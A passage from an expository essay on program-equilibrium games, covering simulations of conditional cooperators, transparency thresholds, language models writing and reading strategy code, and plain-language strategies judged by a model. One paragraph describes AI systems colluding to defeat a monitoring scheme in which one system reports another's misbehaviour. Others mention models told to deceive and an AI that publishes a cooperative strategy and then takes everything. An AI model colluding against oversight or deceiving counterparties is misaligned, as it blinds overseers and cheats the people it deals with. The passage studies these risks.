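The researchers chose the eight programs by hand and accept that the results depend on the choice. When they repeated the analysis with other lists, removing CUPOD did not change the outcome. Adding two "troll" programs, one of which defects only against DUPOC and cooperates even with DefectBot, reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5 per cent. Most of the rest were still defecting when the simulation stopped. A twelve-program list that also included CIMCIC, which looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, brought the share back to 100 per cent. CIMCIC then survived alongside DUPOC in every population, so DUPOC is replaceable.

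Nobody has been able to determine the outcomes of some matches, including two on the original list, DUPOC against DBot and DUPOC against EBot. The main results assume that DUPOC's search fails in both, so it defects. Under the opposite assumption, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting at the end.

This is decent evidence that cooperation can take over from many starting points once a few programs can tell who will cooperate with them. It is much weaker evidence of how often that would happen among programs that people actually write. The researchers call these toy programs, and drawing the starting mixtures evenly gives DUPOC an eighth of the population on average, while a real population might contain no program like it.

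### Cooperation appears at a threshold

Duclaux and colleagues then reduced what the programs learn about each other, using the transparency maps described earlier. Each program receives a belief that puts more probability on opponents that resemble the real one. Two programs count as similar under "behavioural" signals if they act alike against most of the list, and under "syntactic" signals if a few edits would turn one program's code into the other's.

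The study measures transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. At 0 the signal gives no information about the opponent, and at 1 it identifies the opponent exactly. Identifying one of eight programs takes three bits of information, so a transparency of 0.48 is about 1.4 bits.

Each program also has a caution level. It cooperates if it assigns at least that probability to its opponent being one it would knowingly cooperate with. The table lists the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

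| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Beliefs shift only slightly between these two points, but a program switches its act when the total probability crosses the caution level, and a partner that would have gone on cooperating with a defector may then stop.

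A conditional program with a caution level of 1 cooperates only if it assigns zero probability to every opponent it would defect against. The signals in this study leave a little probability on every program unless they identify the opponent exactly. So even at a transparency of 0.99, the most cautious programs still assign some probability to DefectBot, and they defect.

With behavioural signals, three narrow ranges of low transparency are exceptions. Populations there never settle, and both players cooperate in only about a fifth of matches on average. The single threshold also depends on how the undecided matches turn out. If DUPOC's searches succeed, full cooperation still wins at high transparency, but for cautious programs it also appears in separate ranges at lower transparency.

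The researchers study this cooperation partly to guard against it. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on one system to report another's misbehaviour, and cooperation between those two systems would mean collusion. The researchers suggest that designers of such methods should control how much the systems can learn about each other.

### Language models that write the programs

A language model can read code without searching for a formal proof, which might avoid the problem that the 2013 entrants had. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well twelve models do this by asking whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It still got 84.2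 per cent after the researchers removed the comments and replaced every meaningful name in the code with a random string. Programs that act at random were harder for the models to classify, as they had been for the entrants' simulations.

But a player needs to know how its opponent will treat it, and Quinn's program exploited the fact that a program can cooperate with CooperateBot and still defect against others.

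In the second part of the study, copies of the model Kimi K2 played each other. Each copy wrote a Python program to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It then read the program its opponent had just used and wrote a new one. The copies did this ten times in each run, with ten runs for each pairing. The researchers told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

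The main results are payoffs, not rates of cooperation. All three types generally did best against the copies instructed to avoid exploitation. The other two types exploited these copies only moderately, and the deceptive ones did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers also used the payoffs to simulate how the three types would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In a second game, where two players collect coins on a grid and can make each other lose points, the plain payoff-maximisers took over.

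The programs used the opponent's code most in the first of the ten encounters and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and drifted towards variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move. Tit for tat doesn't require access to the opponent's code, so ordinary reciprocity may explain most of the cooperation here, and the experiment provides little evidence about a single encounter.

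It also does not show whether a model cooperates more readily with a copy of itself than with a different model, because every match was between two copies of Kimi K2.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini write code in response to the other player's code, test it, and revise it based on errors and scores. The two players took turns doing this. In three small games, they quickly found the best joint outcome, such as 11 points each in a game where both could lose 30 if their choices didn't match. In a harder game, where two players must meet at the same spot to collect food, the results were unstable, and average performance fell in the later stages.

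These are games of pure coordination, in which both players want the same outcome, so neither has reason to defect. They show that a model can use another player's code to coordinate with it when their interests agree. The prisoner's dilemma is harder because a player who has learned that the other will cooperate can gain by defecting.

### Strategies written in plain language

In Glass's game, each strategy is a short text instead of a program. One player, the "dictator", either shares 60 units equally with the other or takes them all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both texts and decides which choice the dictator's text requires. Each player is the dictator once against every strategy, including its own.

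Glass values an amount *v* at ln(1 + *v*), so that extra units matter less to someone who already has many. Taken together, the two rounds between a pair of players then form a prisoner's dilemma:

| | The other shares | The other takes |
|---|---|---|
| **You share** | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| **You take** | 7.55 | 4.11 |

The temptation to defect is weak with these payoffs. By the formula used earlier for Bob's predictions, cooperating with a player who predicts you is worthwhile if the predictions are right more than about 60 per cent of the time. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, they would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time.

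Among the nine strategies, 55 of the 81 decisions (68 per cent) were to share. Of the 36 pairs of different strategies, both strategies shared in 19. Mirror, which shares with those who would share with it, scored highest, at 59.1. A strategy that always shares scored 48.1, and one that always takes came last with 40.4. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judged the same texts and agreed with 79 and 78 of the original decisions, respectively.

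Mirror is close to FairBot in prose, but it lacks FairBot's guarantee. When two Mirrors meet, their texts are consistent with both players sharing or both taking, as with two people who promise "I will if you will". Two FairBots share because of Löb's theorem. The two Mirrors shared because the model judging them chose that outcome, and Glass accepts that the strategy itself did not determine it. A more suspicious judge could read the same two texts and have both players take.

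Strategies that favour cooperation could still take from each other. Cooperation coalition refuses to share with anyone who shares unconditionally, because unconditional sharers help defectors survive. Chivalry treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. The two therefore take from each other, although both share with Mirror and both take from the strategy that always takes. Glass simulated how the nine strategies would spread from 2,000 random starting mixtures under strong selection. In about 80 per cent of the simulations, the coalition was among the survivors and the unconditional sharers nearly disappeared. In the other 20 per cent, Chivalry and the unconditional sharers it protects both survived. In both cases, players shared with each other in nearly every encounter.

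The main weakness of Glass's experiment is that the judge has nothing at stake. It follows whatever text it is given, so a published strategy is automatically binding. An AI system acting for a client could publish Mirror's text and then take everything. Glass cites a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues in which stronger reasoners defected more readily in one-shot games, and suggests that they might cooperate if they could read the other player's policy. His experiment can't test this, because the model never chooses on its own behalf.

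### Would a follower of causal decision theory do the same?

None of these experiments shows that functional decision theory (FDT) is correct, or that any person or model follows it. Someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT) would also have good reason to submit a conditional cooperator in the program games, because the other player's program reads it.

Glass disagrees, and argues that his game rewards FDT over CDT. He imagines a follower of CDT who decides each round separately and always takes, since taking pays more whatever the other player does. But nobody in his game decides rounds separately. Each author chooses a text, and other players' decisions depend on that text. A follower of CDT can therefore work out that Mirror will earn more than a strategy of always taking. The game rewards commitment, which CDT can also recommend.

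One of his calculations does use reasoning specific to FDT. He supposes that the authors who care about everyone's total payoff all reason alike, so that each in effect chooses for the whole group. He assigns the group a single strategy, lets the other authors adjust to it, and compares the totals. Cooperation coalition came first whether the group made up 5 per cent of the authors or 50 per cent, with Chivalry and Mirror almost level, and always sharing came eighth out of nine. The same kinds of conditional strategy also did best when he had each author choose individually. As he notes, the conclusion doesn't depend on which decision theory the authors follow, so it can't help us decide between the theories.

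People took part in only one of these experiments, the 2013 tournament, and they only wrote the programs. Its results don't show how accurately one person can predict another, and the calculations about Alice and Bob depend on that accuracy.

A better test of FDT would remove the causal link. Two players would choose once, in private, with no visible code and no later rounds. Some would be told they faced a copy of themselves, and others that they faced a different kind of player. A language model that cooperated only with its copy would be acting as FDT recommends, but it might be repeating what it had read about twins in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers would therefore also need games that don't resemble the familiar examples.
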